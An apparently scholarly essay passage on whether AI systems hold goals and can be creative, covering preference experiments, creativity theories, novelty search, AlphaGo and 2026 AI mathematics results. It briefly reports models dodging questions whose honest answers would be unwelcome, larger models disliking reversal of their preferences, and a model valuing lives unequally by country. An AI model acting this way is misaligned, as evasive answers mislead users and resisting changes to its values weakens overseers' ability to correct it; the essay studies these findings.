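A model could also rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured seven models' preferences and asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome an entry would fund preferred the entries written for the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which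 is close to chance. An explicit instruction to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had room to improve.

This result counts against treating the measured preferences as goals, since a system with a goal should change its behaviour when doing so would help achieve that goal. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who will receive the money. Preferences may influence whether a model continues a task more than how well it writes.

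Wang and colleagues avoided hypothetical outcomes by making the models carry out whichever option they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version of it twice as long. Among tasks with the same output length, models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was wider in more capable models. In another experiment, models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Cycles were also rarer in more capable models, which supports Mazeika and colleagues, although this test didn't include Ajayi and colleagues' graded versions.

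Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because training doesn't easily explain them. Developers want models to do dull work and often reward them for it. But people have written a great deal about hating dull work, and a model could have picked up the aversion from their text. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

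### Unintended preferences and chosen ones

A model may not have chosen a preference, even one that its training can't explain. No developer told GPT-4o to value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o considered the question and settled on that figure. People have preferences like this too. A manager may review ten years of hiring and discover a habit of favouring applicants with familiar surnames, which the manager didn't choose and the manager's parents didn't intend. The manager makes a choice only after discovering the habit, by either defending it or starting to read applications with the names removed.

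In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues tested models' preferences about their own preferences by having them evaluate futures in which one of those preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This is what the finality argument predicts, but it doesn't show that the models are incapable of revising their values, since someone can dread being brainwashed and still be open to a good argument.

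A more direct experiment would show a model its exchange rates between lives in different countries and ask whether it wanted to keep them. The experimenter would save the conclusion in the model's notes, then repeat the original choices along with some about countries that the conclusion didn't mention. If the new choices followed the conclusion, the model would have assessed a preference and replaced it. The experimenter would have to avoid hinting at the right answer, since a model trained to please people might change its choices for that reason alone.

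Reasoning makes some models' choices more consistent. It raised GPT-5.4-Nano's score on Ajayi and colleagues' test from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. But a model can become more consistent without giving up any of its preferences. A model that did reject its exchange rates would probably do so because its training had also taught it that all lives count equally. A compatibilist needn't object to that, since the manager who removes the names from applications also learned fairness from other people.

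## What counts as creative novelty

A system could produce something nobody had thought of without questioning its goals. Ada Lovelace denied that a machine could do even this. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

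Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that Lovelace knew only the machines of her time, and that if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have imitated it, given enough memory and speed. He also asked who could be certain that their original work wasn't just the growth of a seed that teaching had planted. This last reply is good because, like Strawson's regress, it applies to people as well as machines. If an idea isn't original when we can trace it to earlier influences, people don't have original ideas either.

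Another version of the objection is that machines can never surprise anyone. Turing answered that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hastily. A critic might reply that the creativity lies in the person who notices the surprise, but Turing pointed out that the same would be true of a surprising book. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing who will win from a given position.

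Surprise is too easy to produce to count as creative novelty on its own. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict new replies from the earlier ones. Hardly anyone would call the program creative, although Turing was using it to argue that watching a machine may not reveal its rules.

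### New to whom, and new in what way

The philosopher Margaret Boden separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old might notice that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and that adding odd numbers in order always gives a square. The ancient Greeks knew this, but the child has still discovered it. Newness to the maker is the better guide to what a mind can do, because being first in history also depends on what other people happened to do. Newness to the maker is hard to establish for a language model, because the idea may be somewhere in its training text.

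Boden also required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable, as *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) explains, and distinguished three ways of reaching one. The first is to combine familiar ideas. Johannes Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type with the kind of screw press that winemakers used. The second is to explore a space of ideas whose rules stay fixed, as Bach did when he wrote preludes and fugues in all 24 major and minor keys. The third is to transform the space by changing its rules, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he stopped writing music in any key.

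Boden used the term "enabling constraints" for the rules that a transformation changes. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) describes these as the assumptions that determine which works are intelligible in a field. This helps explain why many of Schoenberg's first listeners heard only noise.

Of the four test cases, the thermostat does none of these things, and the film recommender at most finds an unexpected match between a viewer and an existing film. A chess engine explores, and can find moves that no person has found, but it can't change how bishops move. A language-model agent combines ideas easily, but it is less clear whether such systems transform anything. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* says that some systems described as doing so have fallen short because they stay within a constrained space.

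### Searching over the rules

In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins restated Boden's theory in terms of sets. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes his starting point as a universe of all conceivable concepts. One set of rules, R, determines which concepts belong to the current space. Another, T, determines how a thinker moves from one concept to the next, and a third, E, determines how good each concept is.

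The twelve notes of the piano's octave can form 12^8, or about 430 million, eight-note tunes. If R allows only the seven white notes, 7^8 remain, or about 5.8 million. If T changes one note at a time and E rates how easy a tune is to sing, exploring means moving through the 5.8 million tunes and keeping the ones that rate well.

A composer transforms the space by searching over rules instead of tunes. For example, the composer could move among the 792 ways to choose seven notes from twelve, rating each scale by the best tunes it allows. In Wiggins's account, transformation is this kind of exploration one level up, and further levels are possible, since the rules for choosing scales could change too. The composer could also change T. By starting to turn whole tunes upside down, the composer may reach tunes that R always allowed but that changing one note at a time would never have produced.

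This seems to remove the contrast with optimisation. If exploration is a search guided by a score, so is transformation, and a programmer could merge the two levels into one search over 4.6 billion pairs of scale and tune. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) accordingly treats the difference between exploration and transformation as one of degree. Either a strict rule or a mere bias in how a search moves can keep it out of a region.

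But the merged search works only because someone has already listed the scales, and quarter-tones and recorded street noise aren't among the 792. Describing them afterwards as points in a space of all possible rules adds very little, as does saying that any behaviour is optimal for some goal. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* also counts a transformation as creative only if it is valued. A piece without a key fails by the standards of music written in one, so E may have to change along with R. This is close to Deutsch's view that thinkers create their objectives as they search. Wiggins's account makes it plausible that a machine could transform a space, but it doesn't follow that optimising a fixed measure over a fixed space would be enough.

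In *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) model creative agents as learners and argue that novelty is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for transformation. If the order of experiences matters, someone's rules can change when they reread an old book and may stay the same when they read a new one.

*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) criticises Boden's categories for making it easy to move from calling AI "sophisticated search" to calling it "not really creative". Wiggins's version of the categories doesn't support that step, because it describes human creativity as search too.

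### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) argued in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that Turing's test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation, encourages programmers to use tricks. To prevent this, they proposed a test that a machine passes only if its designer can't account for how it produced its output.

The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives the condition in more detail. The designer, and anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain the output from the machine's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, so output from a one-off hardware fault doesn't count.

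Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output given enough time. The objection also covers machines that learn, since their builders could work out what data led to the result.

The Lovelace Test seems too easy, because a neural network can apparently pass it by making a mistake. Suppose an image classifier labels a certain photograph of a cat "toaster" every time. The error is repeatable, and the developers may not know how the network's millions of weights produced it.

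The two objections rely on different kinds of explanation. Developers can always say that the network multiplied its input by weights set in training, but they can rarely say why the answer was "toaster" and not "kettle". If the general explanation is enough, no system passes the test. If the designer has to give the specific one, almost any large network passes, but only until researchers work out what happened inside it, even though the network itself hasn't changed. That seems wrong as a test of originality, because a piece by Schoenberg would be no less original if a neuroscientist explained exactly how his brain produced it.

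One proposed fix is to require self-recognition. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) holds that networks that generate text or images come closer to passing, and that a system must also be able to distinguish itself from others, including its creator, and claim the idea as its own. This excludes the classifier. However, a single line of code can add "I thought of this" to any output, so the claim would need support, such as an ability to tell its own ideas from those in its training text.

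Riedl's version drops the explanation requirement. A judge chooses a type of work and sets conditions in ordinary language, such as a bedtime story about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark, and the system has to satisfy the judge. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard as doing no worse than an average person. Language models can now meet many requests like this. The test measures flexibility well, but it no longer addresses Lovelace's objection, because a machine that writes the story is still doing what somebody ordered.

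### Searching for difference

Novelty search instructs a system only to find something different from what it has found before. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested the method on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, using sensors that detect nearby walls and the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm copies the most successful networks with random changes over many generations.

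The usual measure of success would be how close a robot is to the exit when its time runs out. But the maze has dead ends near the exit, with a wall in between. A robot stuck in one scores better than a robot that has set off on the long way round, so the algorithm keeps copying robots that get stuck.

Novelty search rewards a robot for finishing far from where other robots have finished:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points, past or present

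Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots finished 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that finishes at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. A robot that finishes at 9 metres is 6 and 7 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 6.5. Once several robots have finished in a dead end, another robot that finishes there has very low novelty. Robots that reach an unvisited corner have more descendants, even if that corner is further from the exit.

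The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit:

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, aiming for the exit was no better than selecting robots at random. Even in the medium maze, it took three times as many trials as novelty search. Removing two walls from the hard maze eliminated novelty search's advantage, because robots could then finish somewhere new just by wandering into the empty space outside. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is generally better.

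Later experiments with other mazes had similar results. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that in a very hard maze, rewarding progress towards the exit never worked, while novelty search succeeded in 85 of 100 runs. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on earlier trends, succeeded in 99.

### Whether novelty is just another objective

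Novelty search selects robots by their novelty score, so it is a form of optimisation. Lehman and Stanley say that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and *BR-NS* (2021) refers to a "novelty objective". When Lehman and Stanley call the search non-objective in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they mean that it has no final goal set in advance.

The two measures still differ, because the exit keeps the same value however many robots reach it, while a new corner loses value as robots fill it. When the search rewards new corners, no finishing point stays the best, so the search doesn't naturally settle on one.

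The designer still influences the search, however. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, discuss the argument that seeking novelty is a "meta objective", which raises the question of who chose the space to search and why. *Agent Spaces* (2021) says that the subjective choice of what to count as behaviour compromises the method. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots only by where they finished, so a robot that took a winding route counted as the same as one that went straight there.

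In one experiment, they treated all robots that finished at the same distance from the exit as behaving identically, even robots at opposite ends of the maze. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 before. Much of its earlier success had come from a person's judgement about which differences in behaviour should count.

On the website Picbreeder, users evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to vary. Lehman and Stanley report that users have evolved pictures of cars, faces and butterflies, usually from ancestors that looked nothing like them. Users who set out to make a particular kind of picture often failed. When researchers gave the same algorithm some of the finished pictures as targets, it couldn't effectively reproduce them. The successful users varied shapes they liked and found new things to aim for along the way, rather than aiming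 for a car from the start.

Novelty search has no equivalent of the users' sense of what is interesting. Lehman and Stanley admit that long after one robot has reached the exit, the search can keep producing robots that each finish in a slightly different place, which a human observer would find underwhelming.

### Hard to predict, but possible to learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to distinguish interesting novelty from the other kinds by bringing in an observer who learns. The observer sees a system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

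Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

The first condition means that if the observer stops watching, later products will always include some that are harder to predict. The second means that the more products the observer has seen, the better they can predict any given later one.

Suppose three programs each write a new tune every week, and a listener tries to guess the notes. The figures, invented for illustration, are the percentages of notes the listener gets wrong:

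| Program | Tune 20, after hearing 10 | Tune 40, after hearing 10 | Tune 40, after hearing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one tune | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks from twelve notes at random | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Develops its style | 40 | 70 | 45 |

Novelty requires later tunes to be harder to predict, so the error should rise from the first column to the second. Learnability requires that more listening improve prediction, so the error should fall from the second column to the third. Only the third program meets both conditions, though it would have to keep meeting them throughout the sequence to count as open-ended.

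The repeated tune fails because the listener knows it perfectly after one hearing. The random program fails because its output, though always hard to predict, never gets harder. Hughes and colleagues allow that an observer can learn from noise that every outcome is equally likely, but after that the remaining error is just chance. Turing's program on the Manchester computer would fail in much the same way for anyone who saw only its replies. A program that switched to an unrelated style at random intervals might keep producing novelty, but it would fail because hearing the old styles wouldn't help anyone predict the next one.

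Whether a system's output counts as novel and learnable depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues argue that judgements of agency do too. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them novel and learnable. The judgement also depends on the time span. An agent called AdA learned to solve more and more tasks in a virtual world with 25 billion variants, but its novelty levelled off after about a month of training.

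Hughes and colleagues' definition includes Boden's requirement of value only indirectly, by letting the observer decide which features are worth predicting. A program could produce ever more intricate wallpaper patterns that are learnable and increasingly hard to predict, but that nobody wants. An observer who doesn't care about wallpaper would measure the prediction error on something else. This is reasonable, but it means the definition relies on people's sense of what is interesting, as Picbreeder does.

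Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, treating the successive policies it produced during training as its output. It found moves that professionals would almost never have played, and although people who studied its games got better at playing against it, it kept finding new ways to beat them. Its objective throughout was to win at Go, so a system can be open-ended without choosing its own goals. Choosing one's own goals also doesn't require producing anything new, since someone might leave a career in advertising, after much thought, to spend their life copying old manuscripts.

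## What AI discoveries show about machine creativity

The best-known example of a machine finding something new is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game.

One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned from records of human games to predict what a strong player would do next. It gave move 37 a probability of about one in ten thousand, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo used these predictions to decide which moves to examine first, but it judged the moves by how well they turned out. In simplified form, its search next looked at the move with the highest value of:

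Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that a person would play the move. N is the number of look-aheads from the position, n is the number that began with the move, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 5 and the favourite move has an average result of 0.3. A second move has a P of 0.0001, and its Q is 0 because the search hasn't tried it. Its value is 0.0005 × √N, which reaches 0.3 after 360,000 look-aheads. By then the favourite's bonus is almost zero, so the search tries the second move. If the resulting positions look good, that move's Q rises and the search examines it much more closely.

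AlphaGo's goal was to win under the ordinary rules of Go, and move 37 was a new means to that goal. In Boden's terms it is exploration, because the rules had always allowed the move. People explore this way too. Two games later, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo's network also gave odds of about one in ten thousand, and won the game. He retired in 2019, partly because he felt that nobody could beat the machines any more, which is a kind of decision AlphaGo had no way to reach.

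A brilliant move also doesn't show that a program understands the game in every situation. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) cites experiments in which weak programs beat superhuman Go engines by exploiting a persistent blind spot.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test because it has no list of legal moves that a program can try in turn. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians resolved in total from 1992 to 2025, when they resolved at most four a year.

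OpenAI released many of the results together on 6 October and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An internal model had fully or partly solved 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal versions of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

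These results refute some fairly recent predictions and judgements. An article in Scientific American described AI as still nowhere near solving major open problems. After AI models attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad two summers running, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in Live Science that none of them had ever produced anything interesting that people didn't already know, a claim that would be hard to maintain now.

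A more careful sceptic could argue that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. To refute a claim about all objects of some kind, a program only has to generate candidates until one violates the claim, which sounds like what a chess engine does. In August 2026, Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved by then involved finding a counterexample.

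Gowers also warned that it isn't always obvious what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N above which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the claim that above every number there is an odd number that isn't the sum of three primes. But nobody would call N a counterexample to that claim, because the difficult part was proving the result for every odd number above N.

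The later figures don't support the sceptic. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results (21 per cent).

### A new code and an old technique

Two of the year's results show how different these discoveries can be. The first is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose each person in a group has to choose a number from 1 to 10. Many pairs have a rule such as "Ben's number must be three more than Ana's", where 1 follows 10. Once Ana has chosen, only one number for Ben satisfies the rule.

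If all the rules can hold together, the puzzle is easy, since one person's choice settles everyone else's. Khot's conjecture concerns puzzles where some rules must fail. It says that, with a large enough range of numbers, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles where hardly any can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems that seem to have no fast solution.

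Khot's conjecture matters because many other problems depend on it. One is to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A known method always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the best possible result, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Proofs in this area often encode each choice as a long, redundant string, so that checking a few symbols reveals whether the choices are consistent. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, sent her first impressions of OpenAI's proof to her husband, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", built recursively, rather than either of the familiar codes. She still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

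The second result concerns elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating this step leads to infinitely many other solutions in fractions. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting solutions needed to reach all the others, which is one for this curve.

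Mathematicians don't know whether the ranks of elliptic curves have a limit, so they look for curves with higher ranks. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the previous record within days. In October, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. But the searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the race under a headline about AI's current limits.

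AI systems also combine existing ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He recognised it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

| | Source of the problem | Source of the method | Standard of success | Kind of creativity |
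|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | DeepMind set the task | Search guided by trained networks | Winning at Go | Exploration |
| Unique Games proof | Khot | A new code from the model | A correct proof | Possibly transformation |
| High-ranking curves | Number theorists | Elkies's technique | A higher rank | Exploration |
| Solutions using Sauer's trick | OpenAI's list of open problems | A trick from another field | A correct proof | Combination |

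The Unique Games proof is the best candidate for transformation. The model changed the rules of the space if that space contains only arguments that use familiar codes, but not if it contains all valid proofs, because the new code was then in it from the start, just as move 37 was always a legal move. The narrower definition seems more informative, because researchers had looked for a proof for more than twenty years and hadn't found one with the familiar codes. Even so, the model changed only the method. People had set the statement to prove and the standard for a correct proof, and the model changed neither.

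This is also the clearest answer to Lovelace's claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Someone at OpenAI could order a proof of the conjecture without anyone knowing how to produce one.

### Who asks the questions

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, but *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) gives a typical prompt for this kind of work. In it, the user names a problem, may suggest earlier results to build on, and tells the model to keep trying and to produce a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The user therefore supplies the goal and the test, and sometimes part of the method.

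Choosing a problem can itself take a lot of mathematical work. Many of AI's earlier successes came from questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which were ambiguous. Thomas Bloom collected the questions and worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A question with precise wording and a reputation for difficulty already reflects a good deal of human judgement.

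Noam Brown, an OpenAI employee, made the same distinction after an earlier round of results. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes him saying that the company's model Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or "posing interesting new conjectures". He was judging one model, before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, so we can't conclude from his remark that machines are incapable of posing questions.

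Much simpler programs have produced conjectures that people went on to study. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti compared properties of many small networks and proposed inequalities that held for all of them. One was that the average distance between points in a network is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. The mathematician Fan Chung proved it in 1988. But Fajtlowicz had chosen which properties Graffiti compared and how it filtered out dull conjectures.

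Simon Colton's program HR produced the concept of "refactorable numbers", which are whole numbers divisible by their number of divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 divides 9. Colton published results about these numbers, then learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. The concept illustrates Boden's distinction because it was new to the program but not to history.

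Recent models have also produced methods that people have used. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, researchers had adapted the proof technique to disprove another major conjecture. The model came up with the idea that connected the two problems, though people had posed both.

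Human ideas influence AI discoveries more often than the reverse. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Tristan Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa when he announced a result, reached with Alpöge, on how the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down. Drawing on those ideas doesn't make the result unoriginal, since human mathematicians also build on one another's work.

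The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects that people will still be essential for identifying promising questions, according to a release quoted in Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. Experience with Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, suggests that the difficulty is mostly in judging which questions are promising. A computer can generate many conjectures, but a mathematician has to decide which of them deserve a year's work.

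### Proofs that nobody understands

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the race to solve famous problems. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), describes solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn it. A company that aims directly at solutions may get them without the new insight or the discussion and simplification that used to follow.

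This objection is to the goal itself, and it would still apply if every proof were correct and original. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though it came two months later, is an example of what concerned the medallists. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof's Lean code has about 17 million lines, and that Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude filled more than 250,000 pages. He published a four-page paper instead. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

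DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. They consider OpenAI's release a form of pollution because hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the attention this requires.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others, including Gowers, lean towards seeking understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't think either is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan's response points out that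 universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced.

The medallists are right that a solution can come without understanding, but this doesn't show that it isn't creative. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, yet she thought people could learn a lot from it. When she asked Astra for clear statements about one part of the proof, it assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. The quick reuse of the technique from May also suggests that people can learn from at least some of these proofs, though it's too early to tell for the very long ones.

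*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two ideas of progress that help explain the disagreement. In the "checklist model", mathematics advances when people or machines settle problems that mathematicians have already identified as important. In the "generative encounter model", progress is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends partly on human purposes and experience. The 2026 results are major progress under the checklist model, but they are harder to judge under the generative encounter model because their importance will depend on which questions they lead people to ask.

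### An AI in Babylon

The mathematician Alessandro Della Corte (2026) doubts that AI could have produced the history of mathematics. In *All the math we will not see*, he imagines that Babylon had today's AI technology in 600 BC, with only Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics to train on. He thinks hardly anyone would expect this AI to arrive at Archimedes' results on floating bodies, and that an AI trained on the mathematics of 1550 would be unlikely to invent the abstract structures of the twentieth century. Della Corte thinks the many people who are confident that today's AI could take over mathematics from here are underestimating how different future mathematics will be from today's.

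Della Corte's explanation is that mathematics has three ingredients: existing mathematics, stimuli from the world, and the internal work of whoever produces it. For example, mapmaking stimulated geometry, and gambling stimulated the study of chance. An AI model has far more existing mathematics to draw on than any person but almost no contact with the world.

The thought experiment is a little unfair to the machine, because a single Babylonian with the same clay tablets wouldn't have reached Archimedes' results either. Those results took centuries and many people, who had ships to build and land to measure. The fair comparison is with a large community of AI systems that work for a long time and have some contact with the world. Della Corte could reply that today's models lack this contact, but engineers could supply more of it by connecting them to instruments and laboratories.

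The experiment also tests whether the AI would repeat human history. Another human civilisation might have developed excellent mathematics and still failed that test. Della Corte comes close to accepting this when he allows that AI may one day propose meaningful new paradigms. He says the resulting mathematics would be the AI's own and wouldn't replace what people would have produced. That is a good reason for people to keep doing mathematics, but it no longer supports the claim that machines can't be creative.

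The results of 2026 don't settle Della Corte's original doubt, because existing mathematics had already made it possible to ask the questions they answer. But they show that a system with very little contact with the world can produce a correct result that contradicts expert opinion. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a suitable table of answers could make any operation on a quantum computer efficient. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model produced a proof that it is yes.

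### The quantum gravity test

Deutsch's scepticism is about where problems come from, so a longer list of solved problems wouldn't answer it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a hypothetical test in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and can explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He holds that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations", and that people recognise one another as general intelligences by their stories.

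The year's mathematical results make the first half of the test seem less far off, although a theory of physics also has to agree with experiments. They provide no evidence on the second half. If a person prompts a model to "solve quantum gravity", the model hasn't picked the problem, even if it solves it.

Experimenters would also need to check the explanation. Any current chatbot can explain why quantum gravity is important, and could do so just as fluently for a problem somebody had assigned to it. To find out whether the stated reason was the real one, experimenters could give the system time and computing power without a task and record which problems it considered and rejected. If it said it chose quantum gravity because the answer would explain the beginning of the universe, they could show it good evidence that the answer wouldn't, and see whether it switched to another problem.

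The model in OpenAI's October release received about 4,000 problems. The published figures show which of them it solved, but not whether it would have chosen to work on any of them.

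## Predicting a system from the goals attributed to it

Nobody could have written out OpenAI's proofs in advance, but someone who knew how strong the model was could reasonably have bet that it would solve some of the 4,000 problems. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example from chess. He plays too weakly to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster, so he would guess the same next move for both, yet he can predict that Kasparov will win. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on final positions where Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

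Yudkowsky's other example is a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. At each junction, the passenger doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. With twenty junctions, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. The passenger can still be confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city. An astronomer predicts a planet's position by working forward from where it is now, but the passenger doesn't need to know the starting point or any of the turns. They only need to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

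One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that one can predict where the ball will go from the probabilities of each bounce, without mentioning a goal. The same would be true of Kasparov if someone had the probability of every move in every position, but in practice nobody could estimate those probabilities without knowing that he was trying to win.

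A third reader pointed out that a thermostat set to 20 degrees allows the same kind of prediction. The householder can predict the room's temperature weeks ahead but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. So even in a very simple system, an outcome can be easier to predict than the actions that produce it.

With a more capable system, such as a modern chess engine, the gap between the two can be much wider. But the forecast also depends on the opponent. If two equally good engines play each other, attributing the goal of winning to both doesn't help predict which will win. The forecast also depends on attributing the right goal. If the friend is secretly driving to a surprise party, the passenger will predict the wrong destination, and the friend's skill as a driver makes that error more certain.

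### A medical AI with two possible models

The passenger asked for the lift, so they know the friend's goal. But an observer often has to infer a system's goal and beliefs from its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer this way, even with unlimited data.

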